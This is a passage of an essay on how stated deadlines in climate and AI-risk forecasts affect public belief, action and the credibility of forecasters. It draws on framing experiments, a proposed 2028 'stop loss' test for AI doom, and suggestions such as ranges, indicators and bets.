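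### What deadlines do to readers

*Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, from the University of Central Florida, describes an experiment on the 12-year message. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse randomly divided more than 1,000 people from an online panel into three groups. One group read a news article that gave the deadline, another read one that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and the third read nothing.

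People who read the deadline article thought climate change was more severe, and supported political action against it more, than people who read nothing. They also felt more able to do something about it, individually and together. Kohl found no sign that the deadline made people give up. Readers of the refutation also felt more able to help, but they didn't support political action significantly more than the group that read nothing.

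This is good evidence against the prediction that a deadline causes immediate despair. It is weaker evidence that the date made the difference, because an alarming article with no date might have worked just as well. The gap between the two articles doesn't settle this, because one can have a statistically significant effect and the other not, even when the difference between their effects is small enough to be chance. The deadline was still about a decade away, so the experiment didn't test how people react as a deadline gets close or after it passes.

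Tetik and Faro (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, tested two ways of stating the same deadline. Working with a news app, they sent 23,035 users a notification that drought would displace 700 million people either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". Of the users who saw the countdown, 2.5% opened the article, compared with 1.9% of those who saw the date.

In another of their experiments, 295 people chose whether a possible $100 donation should help Andean bears or leatherback turtles. The bears were chosen by 54% of people when the researchers gave the time left before the bears' extinction, and by 41% when they gave the year. The research has since appeared in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. King's College London's *Is that the time?* (2026) recommends countdowns to anyone who wants more public engagement.

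A forecaster may want the opposite. "By the end of 2030" and "within about four years" now mean the same thing, but these results suggest that the second will feel closer. Someone who wants to inform people without adding to their alarm therefore has a reason to give the year. Doing so might also make people less ready for drastic action, but that is a guess, since Tetik and Faro measured clicks and donations.

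Making a threat feel close changes people's beliefs more than their actions. Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) reports on a very large international comparison of messages. Stressing that climate change affects people here and now raised belief in it by 2.3%, more than any other message, but none of the messages got people to do more of a task that got real trees planted. Other appeals sometimes motivate people more than nearness does. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people, and those that stressed social relevance did most to get them to share news articles.

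Abrams could be right about violence even if deadlines do ordinary readers no harm. Suppose an alarming message makes one reader in a million violent. A trial with 23,035 people would almost certainly miss this, but if the message reached 100 million people, it would produce about 100 attackers. Experiments of this size can measure how a deadline affects most people, but not how it affects the rare person Abrams is worried about.

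### If nothing happens by 2027 or 2030

In 2023, some people who fear AI were already worried that they would end up like the boy who cried wolf. They thought that if no catastrophe had happened by 2028, their warnings would look silly just as the danger was becoming acute. Others expected AI to keep doing impressive things, which would make the subject impossible to dismiss. A sceptic answered that impressive and apparently harmless AI would make the public less worried.

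Whatever year a forecast gives, it can lose credibility before then because of a disappointing product. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many people. According to Obsolete, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan then said that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong", although 2027 had not yet begun.

The fable is also a poor guide to forecasts that give probabilities. The boy said there was a wolf when there wasn't one, whereas a forecaster who correctly puts the risk at 20% a year will still see five quiet years in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵). But *Consider chilling out in 2028* says most people treat a 10% risk of disaster either as something that won't happen or as something that certainly will. If so, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could lose the public's trust.

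That post is an unusually clear attempt to settle in advance how people should respond if little has changed by a set date. The writer proposes that if the world in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today", people who fear AI should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He calls this a collective "stop loss order", after an investor's instruction to a broker to sell if a price falls to a set level. Without one, he expects people to say in 2028 that AGI is a little later than they thought but still just around the corner. He suspects that emotional distress drives some of the alarm, and wants a test that could reveal it.

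The replies show how hard it is to agree on such a test. One person objected that 2028 made no sense for about 80% of the predictions on record, because most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. Another preferred 2032 or 2034, since growth in computing power should have slowed by then. A third planned to revise his views heavily in 2035, and had already changed his mind once, when AI was less advanced in 2018 than he had expected. Someone pointed out that a quiet year is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but provides very little evidence of how dangerous it will be.

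The post's condition was vague, as its writer admitted, and it may already be out of date. AI has changed so much since mid-2025 that January 2028 is unlikely to feel the same, even if nothing terrible happens.

The AI Futures Project relies on frequent revision instead of a single decisive date. In April 2026 it said it tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter, and reminded readers that it had promised to move them "in both directions". In January it had invited the public to predict AI's test scores, AI revenues and public opinion about AI for the end of the year. *Into the endgame* has no equivalent, and doesn't explain what readers should conclude if the next generation of AI arrives and no catastrophe follows.

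### Better ways to give a date

A forecaster who gives a range of years could change what an impatient reader decides to do. In the earlier example, seizing a building had a 25% chance of success, while a lawful campaign had a 10% chance over two years and 64% over 20. Someone who is sure she has two years will prefer the seizure. If she thinks two years and 20 years are equally likely, she should prefer the campaign, because its chance of success is the average of 10% and 64%, or 37%. The seizure looks better only if she is more than about 72% sure she has just two years. This is an inference from invented numbers, and none of the experiments above tested it.

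Readers may not see a range even when a forecaster gives one. The IPCC gave a range, but only its earliest year made the headlines. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* explains in the text, but not in the headline, that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess. A forecaster could make the range harder to drop by putting it in the title. The AI Futures Project instead named its scenario after a single year.

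Forecasters can also say what evidence would change their estimate. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues said they were tracking AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. They had previously relied on the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, and admitted that nobody knows what length would amount to full automation. Publishing such measures gives readers something to check besides whether a date has passed. It could also give anxious people a list of signs to watch for, like the wars and disasters that believers in prophecy collect. The list should therefore include signs that the danger is further away, such as companies deciding not to build the next, much larger data centres. The idea that this would calm anyone is also an inference.

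It is harder to say beforehand what an uneventful year will mean, because an explanation given in advance can serve as an excuse. Before the comet of 1986, some of Leland Jensen's followers were already saying that it might be another test of faith. A useful statement commits the forecaster to a loss of confidence. She might say, for instance, that if 2027 ends without AGI, her probability for 2030 will fall from 60% to 40%. Climate campaigners' experience suggests that she should say this well before the date, while people are still listening.

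Bets are a stricter version of the same idea. In the discussion of *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a sceptic offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. But someone who expects extinction has little use for winnings that arrive afterwards, just as Harold Camping's followers had little use for $500 in June. The sceptic would have to pay first and collect a larger sum if the world survived.

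Of these practices, naming useful lawful actions has the best experimental support, though the evidence comes from climate policy. The economist Stantcheva and her co-authors surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries. Videos that explained how climate policies work increased support for them, while videos that only showed the effects of climate change did not. This supports the complaint in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) that Jacob Coxon's warning failed to tell people what to do. The study measured support for policies, so we can only infer that naming lawful actions would keep a desperate person from violence.

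The actions also have to suit the timeline. Calling a legislator about a bill coming to a vote can matter within months. Forecasters with short timelines have done similar work. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and the team has published proposals for regulating AI in the United States.

It is safer to recommend actions that would still be worth taking if the forecast is wrong. Rules that make AI companies report accidents would be as useful in 2045 as in 2028. *Into the endgame* also urges researchers who test methods of controlling AI to leave their jobs immediately, on the grounds that their field is a failure that helps the companies. That is also lawful, but if dangerous AI is 15 years away and the field could have succeeded, researchers who quit will have given up the time they needed.
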